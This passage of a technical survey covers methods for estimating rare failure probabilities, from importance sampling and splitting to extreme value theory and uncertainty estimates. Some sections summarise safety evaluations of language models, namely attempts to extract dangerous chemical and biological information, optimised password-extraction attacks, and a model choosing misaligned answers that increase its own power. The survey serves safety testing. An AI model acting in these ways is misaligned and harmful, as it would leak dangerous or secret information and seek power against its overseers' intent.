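The cross-entropy method is an older way to find a proposal, which *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* also uses during policy training. The method draws a batch of episodes, ranks them by how close they came to failure, fits a new proposal to the worst few percent, and repeats until the batches contain real failures. This requires a graded score, such as the distance to the nearest car. Uesato and colleagues had only a record of whether the agent fell, so almost every episode in a batch would have the same score and the ranking would be meaningless.

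A pass-or-fail signal is less limiting once the batches contain some failures. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) finds that language models' errors are concentrated in parts of the space it draws its tests from, then uses the cross-entropy method to measure very low error rates.

### Missed failure modes

The predictor works only if the final agent fails in ways related to its predecessors' failures. If training has removed the old weaknesses and introduced a new one, the predictor steers tests away from the new weakness. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) reports that the failures of simulators, simplified systems and related policies often do not carry over to the target system. Its method corrects the predictions with a limited number of tests on the target system, and found up to twice as many failures as random sampling and other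 adaptive methods.

A proposal that overlooks one kind of failure is worse than an inefficient one, because its estimate can look precise when it is wrong. Suppose half of the catastrophes on the short route come from ice and half from faulty brakes, each with probability 0.00005. The tester raises the probability of an ice catastrophe to one half and leaves that of a brake failure unchanged. After 100 episodes the estimate is almost always about 0.00005, with an apparent relative error of 10%, although the true value is twice as high. In about 1 run in 200, a brake failure occurs. It has a weight of 1, so it adds 0.01 to the estimate, which is then about 100 times too high. These rare overestimates balance the usual underestimates and make the method unbiased, but a tester who does a single run will probably not see one.

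In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022) used reinforcement learning to train a proposal that chooses disturbances step by step, and tested it on a controller that balances a pendulum against random pushes. The pendulum fell about twice in 100,000 episodes, to the left or to the right. With 50,000 episodes, plain Monte Carlo was wrong by about 100% on average, because only one fall was expected. A single learned proposal was wrong by 51%, and the errors in ten runs had a standard deviation of only 2 percentage points. It had found only one of the two directions, so it underestimated the risk by about half nearly every time, and repeating the test would not have revealed the mistake. Two proposals, each free to specialise in one direction, cut the average error to 10%.

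Learned proposals are prone to missing failure modes because reinforcement learning normally looks for the single best behaviour. Rose, Mair and Garrahan (2020) point out in *A reinforcement learning approach to rare trajectory sampling* that maximising a reward would yield only the trajectories with the greatest weight, whereas a good sampler has to produce every relevant trajectory in proportion to its weight. They show that such a sampler can be trained by including in the reward a penalty for departing from the original dynamics. The penalty keeps the sampler random, but it still has to encounter a failure mode before it can learn to reproduce it.

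Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020) argue in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* that importance sampling can underestimate the risk of learned, black-box systems without any sign of the error in its diagnostics. They propose instead estimating bounds on the failure probability, using a neural network that learns which conditions lead to failure.

A common safeguard is the defensive mixture, in which the tester draws a share λ of the episodes from the true distribution so that no weight can exceed 1/λ. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses this limit to derive a high-confidence bound on the failure probability. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) uses a similar mixture to evaluate a Go2 robot that fails 3.6 times in 10,000 episodes. Fifty ordinary trials of that robot would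 have less than a 2% chance of including a failure.

The mixture prevents enormous weights but does little to find failures that the proposal has missed. By the 3/n rule, if n tests produce no unexpected failure, we can be 95% confident that the combined probability of all overlooked kinds of failure is below 3/(λn). With 100 tests and λ = 0.1, the bound is 0.3. Obtaining this bound therefore requires at least as many tests as plain Monte Carlo. Corso and colleagues found that a defensive mixture did not improve their estimates, probably because none of their samples from the true distribution included a fall.

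### Long episodes

The weight of an episode is the product of the weights of its steps. If the step weights are independent, with an average of 1 and a variance of 0.1, the average square of the episode's weight is 1.1 to the power of the number of steps. This is 6.7 after 20 steps, the length of the pendulum episodes, and about 14,000 after 100. At 100 steps, a few episodes have huge weights and most have weights near zero, so it takes about 1.4 million episodes to estimate even the average weight, which should be 1, to within 10%.

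The product of the weights does not have to vary this much. Let V(s) be the probability of failure from state s. If the disturbance fully determines the next state s′, the best proposal multiplies the natural probability of each disturbance by V(s′)/V(s), the factor by which it changes the probability of failure. The weight of each step is then V(s)/V(s′). Over a whole episode these fractions cancel, leaving only the failure probability of the starting state, so every failure has the same weight, however long the episode. But this requires an accurate V in every state along the way, and small errors again multiply. Corso and colleagues trained one of their two methods this way and reported that both failed in first trials with high-dimensional disturbances.

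Zhao and Chen (2025), in *When Machine Learning Meets Importance Sampling*, studied the same explosion in queues like those in telecommunication networks, and proposed a marginal weight that does not depend on the whole path. Another solution is to change the probabilities at only a few steps. Feng, Sun and colleagues, in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, tested self-driving systems in simulated traffic that mostly behaves like real traffic. At selected moments, one nearby vehicle may make an adversarial move, such as cutting in, with a probability chosen by a neural network. The other steps stay close to their natural probabilities, so their weights are near 1. If the weights at 5 steps out of 100 have a variance of 0.1 and the rest have none, the factor of 14,000 shrinks to 1.6.

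Feng and colleagues trained this network only on the dangerous moments by discarding every state in which a crash was not possible within about a second and joining up the rest. In a preliminary task where the network just had to cause crashes, this removed 99.3% of the steps. The network learned to cause crashes, while one trained on all the data made no progress. Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024) report in *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems* that existing methods of recognising dangerous states tend either to raise too many alarms or to miss some of the danger.

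The source of the training data mattered too. When the network learned from traffic that it controlled itself, the crash rate in the tests rose, but the corrected estimate came out too low. The episodes that contribute most to the variance are those that the current proposal rarely produces, so a network that sees only its own episodes learns little about them. Feng and colleagues solved this by collecting the data with a separate, fixed policy. They then counted the tests needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%:

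| Setting | Natural traffic | Adversarial traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car on a highway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Real car on an urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

On the 400-metre highway, the adversarial traffic made crashes about 20,000 times as common, but the test was only 2,100 times faster because the crashes had uneven weights. The 91,000 tests contained about 290 crashes but gave only as much precision as 30 equally weighted crashes would.

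The simulated results are more trustworthy than the track results because Feng and colleagues checked them against 234 million episodes in natural traffic, and the two methods agreed on the rates of the different types of crash. On the tracks, a real car drove among virtual vehicles, and nobody could run 25 million such tests to check the answer. The estimate in every row is also unbiased only with respect to the simulated traffic. If real drivers cut in more often than the traffic model assumes, the weights carry that error into the crash rate. The tests covered other vehicles and the shape of the road, but not the weather.

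Waymo's researchers report more modest gains on real driving data. *Rate-Informed Discovery via Bayesian Adaptive Multifidelity Sampling* (Sinha, Nikdel and colleagues, 2024) describes an adaptive method whose estimates had one-fifteenth the variance of plain Monte Carlo and one-sixth that of importance sampling. By those figures, the paper's version of importance sampling reduced the variance by a factor of only 2.5. The adaptive method also discovered ten times as many problems as either alternative.

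A language model acting as an agent also produces long episodes, since each action depends on all the text before it. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) build the proposal by altering the model's parameters until the unwanted event becomes more frequent. A second term in the training objective keeps the estimate stable. They tested this on more than 300 events, some with a probability of one in a billion, in models of about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. They had independent estimates of every event's probability, so they could check the results.

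### Splitting an episode into stages

Splitting methods copy the episodes that come closest to failure, without changing the simulator's probabilities. The tester defines a series of levels that lead towards failure and runs a batch of episodes until some reach the first level. The tester then makes many copies of those episodes and continues each copy with fresh randomness until some reach the second level, and so on. The failure probability is the product of the fractions that get through each stage. For example, if one episode in ten gets through each of four stages, the failure probability is 1 in 10,000.

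In the variant with two faults, brake failure is an obvious intermediate level. Each stage has a probability of 0.01, and 19,800 attempts at each, or 39,600 in total, give a combined relative error of 10%. The same error would take a million full trips. Splitting uses no weights that could become very large, and the tester does not need to know any of the probabilities, but the simulator must be able to save a state and restart from it. Splitting does not help in the original short route, because the catastrophe there is a single chance event with nothing leading up to it.

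For most systems the tester also needs a score that measures how close an episode is to failure, as in the cross-entropy method. There is no natural score for how close a prompt comes to making a language model violate its safety policy, so *SCARCE* (2026) learns how failures differ from ordinary cases using the internal activations of Llama Guard, a model that screens text for unsafe content. If a route to failure scores as safe, the tester discards the episodes on that route and will usually underestimate the probability of failure.

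### Joining partial trajectories

Temporal-difference learning can use the same idea without copying episodes. *The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction* (Cheng and Weare, 2024) analyses a version called least-squares temporal-difference learning. The method counts how often each state leads to each other state in many short pieces of behaviour, some just a single step long. It then puts these frequencies into the Bellman equation and solves for all the values at once. If failure is given a value of 1 and a safe ending a value of 0, the solution estimates the probability of failure from each state.

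The data need not contain a complete trip from start to catastrophe. In the variant with two faults, some pieces show how often the brakes fail and others show how often a vehicle with failed brakes meets an icy bend. The Bellman equation multiplies the two frequencies, and with 19,800 pieces from each state the relative error is again 10%. The method averages at each state before it multiplies, so the factors are already fairly accurate. Importance sampling instead multiplies noisy weights within each episode and averages only afterwards.

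Cheng and Weare show that the worst-case reasoning that would normally lead numerical analysts to expect this to fail is far too pessimistic here. In the worst case, when an event takes a long time to occur, the Bellman equation can magnify small errors in the transition probabilities enormously. But when the probabilities are estimated by counting, the variance of each estimate is at most proportional to the probability itself, so a transition that rarely happens also has a small error.

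Their main theorem concerns processes with n states. With pieces one step long, the squared relative error after M observed transitions is, for large M, at most about

K n³ / M,

where K does not depend on n. For plain Monte Carlo, both the length of the episodes and the relative error can grow exponentially with n. The theorem has three conditions:

- Every state from which the process can continue must be the starting point of a reasonable share of the pieces, at least some constant divided by n.
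- It must be possible to get from any such state to any other state through transitions that each have at least a fixed probability c, however large n is.
- The probability of jumping directly to a distant state must fall off quickly with distance, about as fast as the tail of a Gaussian.

The last two conditions describe a rare event reached through steps that are not themselves rare. Cheng and Weare's example is a process that moves along a line and tends to linger in three places. The time to escape from the middle grows exponentially with the length of the line, although every step towards the exit has a probability of at least 0.13. In simulations with 20, 40 and 80 states, the squared relative error for a fixed number of pieces grew more slowly than n³. The short route does not fit this description because its catastrophe is a single transition with probability 0.0001, so the method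 needs as many episodes there as plain Monte Carlo.

The first condition is the hardest to meet in practice. When Cheng and Weare drew the starting states from the natural long-run distribution of the process, the error grew exponentially again. With 80 states, the equations usually had no solution because the data contained no pieces from some of the states. In the two-fault example, if every observed trip starts with working brakes, only 1% of trips provide any information about driving without them, and reaching a relative error of 10% takes a million trips, as with plain Monte Carlo. The data must include enough driving with failed brakes, whether the tester starts the simulator in that state or vehicles get into it in other ways.

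The length of the pieces also affects the error. In a slower 40-state version of the process, which often stayed in the same state, pieces of about 30 steps gave the smallest error. With much longer pieces, the method becomes plain Monte Carlo.

The theorem applies to a table with a separate entry for every state. Thirty yes-or-no facts already give about a billion states, which makes n³ about 10²⁷. Agents with that many states approximate the values with a neural network, a case Cheng and Weare leave to future work. They also note that, even with a table, the standard online form of temporal-difference learning, which adjusts the values slightly after each step, converges very slowly when the event takes a long time to occur.

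## Predicting extreme outcomes from milder ones

Importance sampling and splitting need a simulator that the tester can control. A tester who has only a record of past outcomes can instead fit a curve to the moderately bad ones and extend it to outcomes worse than any on record. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima and tails, gives the form of the curve. This method can greatly reduce the data needed when mild and severe failures have the same cause, but if the causes differ, the forecast can be wrong by any amount.

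### Fitting the tail above a threshold

Extreme value theory usually works with losses. A loss is a return with its sign reversed, so catastrophes lie in the upper tail and CVaR is the average of the largest fraction α of losses. The standard method, peaks over threshold, keeps only the losses above a threshold u and records by how much each one exceeds it. If the threshold is high enough, these exceedances Y nearly follow a generalized Pareto distribution:

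P(Y > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

A theorem from the 1970s guarantees this for a wide class of distributions, including most common continuous ones (Hitz, Davis and Samorodnitsky, *Discrete Extremes*, 2017).

The scale σ sets the typical size of an exceedance, and the shape ξ sets how slowly the tail falls off. At ξ = 0 the tail is exponential. A positive ξ gives a heavier tail that falls as a power of y, and a negative ξ limits exceedances to at most σ/|ξ|. CVaR exists only if ξ is below 1.

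The simplest way to estimate both parameters is to match the mean m and the variance v of the observed exceedances:

ξ = ½(1 − m²/v), σ = m(1 − ξ).

This formula always gives a ξ below ½, so it understates tails so heavy that their variance is infinite.

To get from the fitted curve to CVaR, let s be the probability of exceeding u divided by α. The curve reaches probability α at

VaR = u + (σ/ξ)(s^ξ − 1).

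Losses beyond this point again follow a generalized Pareto distribution with the same ξ but a larger scale, and they exceed the VaR by (σ + ξ(VaR − u))/(1 − ξ) on average. Adding the two gives

CVaR = u + σ/(1 − ξ) × [1 + (s^ξ − 1)/ξ].

Suppose that 5% of losses exceed u, that σ = 2, and that the tester wants the average of the worst 0.1%, so s = 50. CVaR is then u + 12.9 if ξ is 0.1 and u + 24.1 if ξ is 0.3. With 2,000 episodes, the usual estimate would average the two worst losses, while the fitted curve uses about 100 exceedances and is much steadier. But even with maximum likelihood, the more efficient method, the standard error of ξ is about 0.12, so the data can't reliably distinguish 0.1 from 0.3. The uncertainty also grows as the curve is extrapolated further. For the worst 0.001%, CVaR is u + 32 if ξ is 0.1 and u + 116 if ξ is 0.3.

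Choosing the threshold involves a trade-off between bias and variance. A low threshold leaves many exceedances to fit, but they include fairly ordinary losses, which may follow a different curve and so bias the estimate. A high threshold makes the theorem's approximation more accurate but leaves little data. Of 2,000 losses, 400 lie above the 80th percentile and only 20 above the 99th. If ξ is around 0.2, the standard error of its estimate is 0.06 with the lower threshold and 0.27 with the higher one.

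### Training a policy on the fitted tail

Davar, Godin and Garrido (2024), in *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients*, used the fitted CVaR to train policies. Statisticians often choose the threshold by looking at a plot, which is impractical when every policy update needs a new threshold. The paper's algorithm therefore tries 20 thresholds between the 79th and 98th percentiles, tests how well the generalized Pareto distribution fits the losses above each, and picks a low one among those that pass. If none passes, it uses the empirical CVaR, which is the average of the worst sampled losses.

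In their first experiment, the policy's single parameter set the scale of an artificial loss. Each update used 2,000 losses with α = 0.002, so empirical CVaR depended on only the four largest. Training on the fitted tail approached the best parameter faster than training on empirical CVaR for all three tail shapes tested (0.4, 0.6 and 0.8), and the difference grew as the tail got heavier. The test favoured the fitted tail because the losses followed a generalized Pareto distribution exactly.

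The second experiment was more realistic. A financial institution has sold a stock option and can offset part of its risk by buying other options, which are expensive. The policy is a single number, the fraction of one type of risk to offset. Davar and colleagues simulated a million price paths for each of several fractions and found that the best was about 0.6 at α = 0.001. They then trained with 1,000 or 10,000 paths per update. The fitted tail gave much smaller errors than empirical CVaR, especially with 1,000 paths, where empirical CVaR is the single worst loss. Neither method converged on the best fraction, because both estimates are biased in finite samples.

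Both experiments used only one parameter because the algorithm needs more simulation for each parameter added. To find the gradient, it changes one parameter slightly, simulates another batch of episodes, refits the tail, and measures the change in CVaR. A policy with a thousand parameters would need a thousand extra batches for every update.

Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, removed this limit. With the threshold held fixed, the estimates of ξ and σ are smooth functions of the mean and variance of the exceedances, which depend smoothly on the policy if each simulated loss does. Software can therefore differentiate through the whole calculation and get the gradient for all policy parameters at once. The method still uses empirical CVaR when no threshold passes the tests or when fewer than two losses exceed it. Pérez Mendoza and Godin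 stress that passing a test doesn't prove that the true tail has the assumed shape.

They first checked the method on an artificial problem with two parameters, 2,000 losses per update and a known optimum of (2, −1). After 100 updates it reached about (1.99, −0.99), and empirical CVaR took a similar path. They then trained a neural network to hedge an option that pays out only if the stock rises by more than 40% within 63 trading days. Rare upward jumps in the simulated market make such rises possible. The network had about 9,900 parameters, far too many for the older method.

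In four training runs at α = 0.001, the fitted tail lowered CVaR faster during the first 15 or so passes through the data and varied less between runs. After about 20 passes the two methods had similar CVaR. Pérez Mendoza and Godin then compared trained policies on 100,000 ordinary price paths and on 3,000 paths from the 0.1% with the largest option payouts:

| Hedging loss | Ordinary paths, empirical CVaR | Ordinary paths, fitted tail | Extreme paths, empirical CVaR | Extreme paths, fitted tail |
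|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −1.31 | −1.31 | 17.49 | 10.03 |
| 95th percentile | 6.23 | 6.11 | 49.22 | 35.46 |
| Maximum | 50.09 | 48.80 | 114.27 | 84.36 |

The advantage on extreme paths appeared with 50,000, 100,000, 200,000 and 400,000 training paths, and neither method clearly improved with more data. Pérez Mendoza and Godin caution that these results do not show an equal reduction in overall risk. The extreme paths are those with the largest payouts, but a policy may lose most on other paths. In the four training runs, the two methods ended with about the same CVaR. *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead uses the fitted tail to constrain an extreme quantile of cost.

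### Forecasting from risk scores

Unlike hedging losses, which vary in size, many failures either happen or don't, such as a language model giving out dangerous information instead of refusing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) wanted to forecast whether any of 100,000 attempts to extract such information would succeed, after testing perhaps a few hundred attempts, none of which succeeded. They replaced the yes-or-no outcome with each query's elicitation probability p, the probability that the model's response shows the unwanted behaviour. When the behaviour is one specific output, p can be calculated directly from a single run of the model, even if it is far too small to detect by sampling. Even when the model refuses every query, p therefore shows which queries were more likely to produce the behaviour.

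The method converts each query's probability p of producing a failure into a score, ψ = −log(−log p). The upper tail of these scores is often close to exponential, so the logarithm of the fraction of queries scoring above ψ falls roughly in a straight line as ψ rises. The method fits a line to the ten highest scores and extends it to predict the riskiest query in a larger set. Along this line, every tenfold increase in the number of queries divides −log p for the riskiest query by the same factor. For example, if the riskiest of 100 queries has p = 10⁻⁸ and the riskiest of 1,000 has p = 10⁻⁴, the exponent halves with each tenfold increase, so the forecast is 10⁻² for 10,000 queries and 10⁻¹ for 100,000, although a test of 1,000 queries would almost certainly produce no failure.

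Jones and colleagues tested this on queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, while a log-normal curve fitted to all the scores was too low 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the forecasts that were off by more than a factor of ten missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Most of those misses must have involved tiny probabilities, because the average absolute error was below 0.02.

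The method also worked with p estimated from 100 or 500 sampled responses to each query, although this takes much more compute. In another test, the method forecast the highest probability, across different system prompts, that a model would choose a misaligned answer, such as one that increased the model's own power. The average absolute error was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal curve. All these tests drew the evaluation and deployment queries from the same distribution, and no deployment was more than about a thousand times larger than its evaluation set.

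*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also measures the risk of individual queries, then uses extreme value theory to forecast the highest risk among unseen queries. The forecast depends on the fraction of queries whose risk exceeds some limit. When no tested query exceeds that limit, extreme value theory is needed to estimate the fraction.

### Searching for failures or extrapolating to them

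Extrapolation can also start from the numbers inside a neural network. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared this with importance sampling. Wu and Hilton fed eight kinds of random text into small language models with one, two or four layers, and estimated how often a given token (a word or part of a word) would be the model's top prediction. They measured the true probabilities, which lay between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, using about 4.3 billion random inputs. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, so random sampling would almost never produce the event.

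The paper's main extrapolation method records the model's internal activations just before it makes its prediction. It splits each set of activations into a part along a direction that favours the target token and a remainder, then combines every such part with every remainder. If the two parts are independent, n real inputs provide n² artificial sets of activations, or up to 4.3 billion within the budget. Two versions of importance sampling, which searched for inputs that produced the token, gave better estimates. A simpler extrapolation, which fitted a Gaussian to the gap between the scores of the target token and the top prediction, was barely better than guessing a constant.

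The comparison depended on how Wu and Hilton scored the estimates. For a true probability p and an estimate q, they used the penalty p/q − ln(p/q) − 1. The penalty is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low, 1.4 for one ten times too high, and infinite for an estimate of zero. Because many estimates were zero, they first adjusted each method's results with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which a tester would not have in practice.

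Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the test with a penalty that stays finite when the estimate is zero and so needs no adjustment. For the rarest events, importance sampling often found no input that produced the token and returned zero, while extrapolation with paired activations tended to overestimate. They also tried splitting, applied to activations instead of episodes. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, splitting beat extrapolation with paired activations on two of the three models and tied on the third. When underestimates were penalized much more, extrapolation did better because it tended to overestimate. A tester therefore has to decide which error is worse before choosing a method.

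In some cases no search can succeed. Wu and Hilton's example is SHA-256, a function that scrambles its input into 256 bits so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen output. Importance sampling would find no such input and estimate the probability of that output as zero, but treating the output as random gives 2⁻²⁵⁶. Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation partly for this reason. They also hope that developers could train a model to lower the estimated probability of a failure without first having to find an example of it.

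### Failures with a different cause

Extrapolating from mild outcomes to severe ones assumes that both lie on the same curve. Records of moderate delays can help us predict long delays, because traffic causes both, but not whether a bridge on the route will collapse.

On the short route, every loss is either −10 or 1,000. A run of 1,000 trips usually contains no catastrophe, so no loss exceeds −10 and there is nothing to fit. If the run contains several catastrophes, the exceedances over any threshold from −10 up to 1,000 are all equal, so their variance v is zero and the formula for ξ divides by zero. Hitz and colleagues warn that the generalized Pareto approximation need not hold for discrete outcomes. It cannot hold here because the largest loss is always the same number. The training methods above would fall back on empirical CVaR and have the same errors. A sparse reward that records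 only success or failure causes the same problem.

A little ordinary variation makes the problem worse, because a curve can then be fitted but gives a misleading estimate. Suppose traffic gives the returns of ordinary trips a bell-shaped spread around 10, with a standard deviation of 0.1. After 1,000 trips without a catastrophe, a curve fitted to the slower trips would give a CVaR of about 9.7 at α = 0.001, while the true value is about −91. The agent would choose the short route, and a goodness-of-fit test would probably not reveal the error, since the curve describes the traffic delays well.

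Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, analysed how this problem affects the forecasts of Jones and colleagues. They split the error in the highest forecast score into three main parts:

- The rank term is noise from the random positions of the few highest scores in the test. Apart from its scale, its distribution is the same for every model, and with ten scores it makes forecasts too high on average.
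- The curvature term appears when the tail is not straight. Forecasts are too high if the tail is lighter than exponential and too low if it is heavier.
- The occupancy term appears when deployment includes a rare kind of input that the test missed. It always pushes the forecast down.

Testing more inputs of the common kind reduces the first two terms for many tails, but it does not reveal the missing kind. Fitting a generalized Pareto distribution instead of the straight line can correct for curvature, but Schwarzer and Niekum point out that this cannot account for a kind of input absent from the data. They also proved that test and deployment inputs can have score distributions that are nearly identical by two standard measures of distance, yet have one-in-n scores that differ by any amount once n is large enough.

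This problem also occurs in practice. Schwarzer and Niekum took real user prompts marked as toxic and scored each by the probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest score was too low for all eleven language models they tested, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose for its large error, the forecast was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude.

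Forecasts from real prompts can also be too high. With 5,000 tested prompts and 50,000 in deployment, the average forecast was too high for four of the five scores examined, including response length and a toxicity rating. A suspected cause is that some of these scores approach a maximum, so the tail flattens while the forecast line keeps rising. A tester who doesn't know the shape of the tail can't simply add a safety margin in one direction.

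### Changing the score or the model

One reply to the objection is to measure something that varies even when nothing fails. On the short route, the tester might record how close the wheels came to losing their grip on each trip. If catastrophes come from skidding, trips where the wheels nearly lost their grip provide evidence about them, and a curve fitted to the measurements could predict a skid even if none has happened yet. These measurements don't help predict catastrophes caused by brake failure.

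As a second reply, Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model to make the forecast more accurate. They repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small fit set, which stands in for the test, and a large deployment set. They forecast the highest deployment scores from the fit set and train the model to reduce the forecast's squared error. Because the deployment sets include the rare kinds of input, this training can bring the scores of those inputs into line with the rest.

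A model can become less safe as its forecasts become more accurate. In one unrestricted run, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of failure rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. Schwarzer and Niekum's main method therefore blocks any adjustment that directly raises a risk score.

They tested it in two settings where the fit set usually misses the rare inputs. In the password game, a language model with 0.6 billion parameters has to keep a password secret. Most prompts are moderately difficult attempts to extract it, and 0.32% are attacks optimised against the model. The deployment set has 891 prompts and the fit set has 44, so about 87% of fit sets contain no optimised attack. In the gridworld, an agent has to reach a goal on a grid, and about 0.15% of layouts contain many traps. The fit set has 96 layouts and the deployment set has 1,920. The score is regret,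 which is how far the agent's average return falls short of the best possible.

Schwarzer and Niekum compared their method with training that simply lowers risk or raises return, and with calibration, which applies a linear correction to the forecasts. The table shows the factor by which each approach reduced the squared forecast error:

| Approach | Password game | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration alone | below 6 | 6 |
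| Direct training | below 6 | 15 |
| Direct training and calibration | below 6 | 26 |
| Forecast training | about 60 | 14 |
| Forecast training and calibration | about 75 | 52 |

A 60-fold reduction in squared error means the typical error shrank about eightfold. Forecast training also lowered the highest probability of leaking a password by about 40 orders of magnitude and cut the worst regret in the gridworld by a factor of 3.5. In the gridworld, however, it beat direct training only with calibration.

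Some of the improvement in the password game may not reflect the shape of the tail. Training lowered the risk scores and moved them closer together, and a line fitted to closely spaced points has small errors whatever their pattern. In a later version of the game, with stricter instructions to the model, Schwarzer and Niekum adjusted the results to remove this effect. The adjusted results showed that their main method made the forecast worse. They then added constraints that kept the scores spread out and close to their original values. With these constraints, the squared error fell by a factor of only 4.4, but most of that reduction remained after the adjustment.

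The same constraints reduced the error by a factor of 3.2 on the toxic prompts, and the models still answered ordinary questions normally. Earlier training runs on those prompts had also improved the forecasts, but they ruined the models, whose replies were often mostly asterisks.

Forecast training also needs many scored inputs that already include the rare kinds. When Schwarzer and Niekum drew the fit sets only from the mildest family of password attacks and the deployment sets from the other families, the original model's squared error rose from 3.1 to 13.8. Training on the same split reduced this error by a factor of about 59, but it required examples of the harsher attacks. Schwarzer and Niekum did not test a kind of attack that was missing from both the fit sets and the training data.

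## How uncertain the risk estimate itself is

A tester whose data lack some kind of failure needs a warning that the risk estimate is unreliable. The usual tools measure how much the data vary or how much several models disagree. When the data contain no failures, these tools have nothing to measure, so a dangerous policy can get a low risk estimate without any such warning.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

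Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the outcomes themselves. Nobody can predict whether the next trip on the short route will be the 1 in 10,000 that ends in catastrophe, however many trips they have seen. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance of the process that produces the outcomes, such as not knowing whether the probability of catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million, and more data reduces it.

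*Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) argues that the boundary between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty depends on the modelling assumptions. Ice appears random to an agent that cannot measure the road's temperature, but an agent with a thermometer can learn when to expect it.

Rare events make the two kinds hard to separate in practice. Suppose the agent completes 10,000 trips on the short route without a catastrophe. A perfectly safe route would always produce this record, and the real one produces it 37% of the time. The record is only 2.7 times as likely if the route is safe, so it is weak evidence of safety. As *Inferring the success parameter p of a binomial model from small samples* points out, the likelihood (1 − p)ⁿ is almost flat for values of p far below 1/n, so the trips provide almost no evidence for choosing between those values.

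### The bootstrap and ensembles on a clean record

The bootstrap is a standard way to put an interval around an estimate. The tester draws n returns at random from the n recorded, allowing repeats, recalculates the estimate, and does this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. After 10,000 clean trips, every return is 10, so every recalculated CVaR is 10 and the interval has zero width, but the true CVaR at α = 0.001 is −91. Since 37% of runs of this length are clean, the 95% interval misses the true value at least 37% of the time.

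If the record contains one catastrophe, some resampled records omit it and others include it three times, so the interval runs from −293 to 10. Two testers who have each driven the route 10,000 times know it about equally well, but if only one of them has recorded a catastrophe, that tester gets an interval 303 wide and the other gets no interval.

An ensemble is a group of models that learn the same task separately, and their disagreement is used to measure epistemic uncertainty. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) describes a common way to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty when each model predicts a distribution of returns. The variance between the models' predictions is the epistemic part, and the variance of the average distribution is the aleatoric part. If the models learn from 10,000 trips without a catastrophe, they can all predict a return of exactly 10,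 and both parts are then zero. *Variance-Gated Ensembles* (2026) proves that its own measure of epistemic uncertainty is zero whenever all models agree. Resampling the data for each model, as the bootstrapped ensemble in *SENTINEL* (2021) does, cannot help here because no resample contains a catastrophe.

Ensembles are more useful when the danger lies in unfamiliar situations. *UNIQ* (2026) cites earlier evidence that their members agree on inputs like those in the training data and disagree on others, although how much they disagree varies by task. On the short route, however, the catastrophe happens in a situation the agent has met 10,000 times.

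Even when ensemble members disagree, they may disagree too little. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) tested ensembles that predict how a robot will move. Predicting 100 steps ahead, an ensemble of separately trained models gave intervals that should have contained the true outcome 68% of the time but did so only 15% of the time. Its actual errors were 5.2 times as large as predicted. An ensemble whose members shared part of their network was about twice as overconfident.

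### How the prior sets a Bayesian estimate

A Bayesian tester starts with a prior, a distribution that expresses how plausible each value of p is before any trips, and updates it with the data. The usual choice is a Beta(a, b) distribution, for which the mean estimate after n clean trips is

a / (a + b + n),

or about a/n when n is large. The tester chooses a, so the estimate is proportional to a number that does not come from the data.

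The table shows the result of 10,000 trips without a catastrophe for each of three priors. The agent knows how large the loss from a catastrophe would be and uses the mean estimate as the probability of one. The long route has a CVaR of 9 under all three priors.

| Prior | Mean estimate of p | CVaR, short route, α = 0.1 | CVaR, short route, α = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 0.0001 | 8.99 | −91 |
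| Jeffreys, Beta(½, ½) | 0.00005 | 9.50 | −40 |
| Beta(0.01, 9.99) | 0.000001 | 9.99 | 8.99 |

Statisticians often recommend the uniform and Jeffreys priors to people who want to assume little. Here the two priors give risk estimates that differ by a factor of two, which lead to different choices of route at α = 0.1. The estimate from the uniform prior almost exactly matches the true probability, but only by coincidence, because it would be the same after 10,000 trips on a perfectly safe route. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) calls estimates from a uniform prior a common approach in safety applications. The choice of prior hardly matters when events are common. *Bayesian sequential analysis of adverse events with binary data* (2025) found similar results under both priors, with event counts as high as 44 out of 100.

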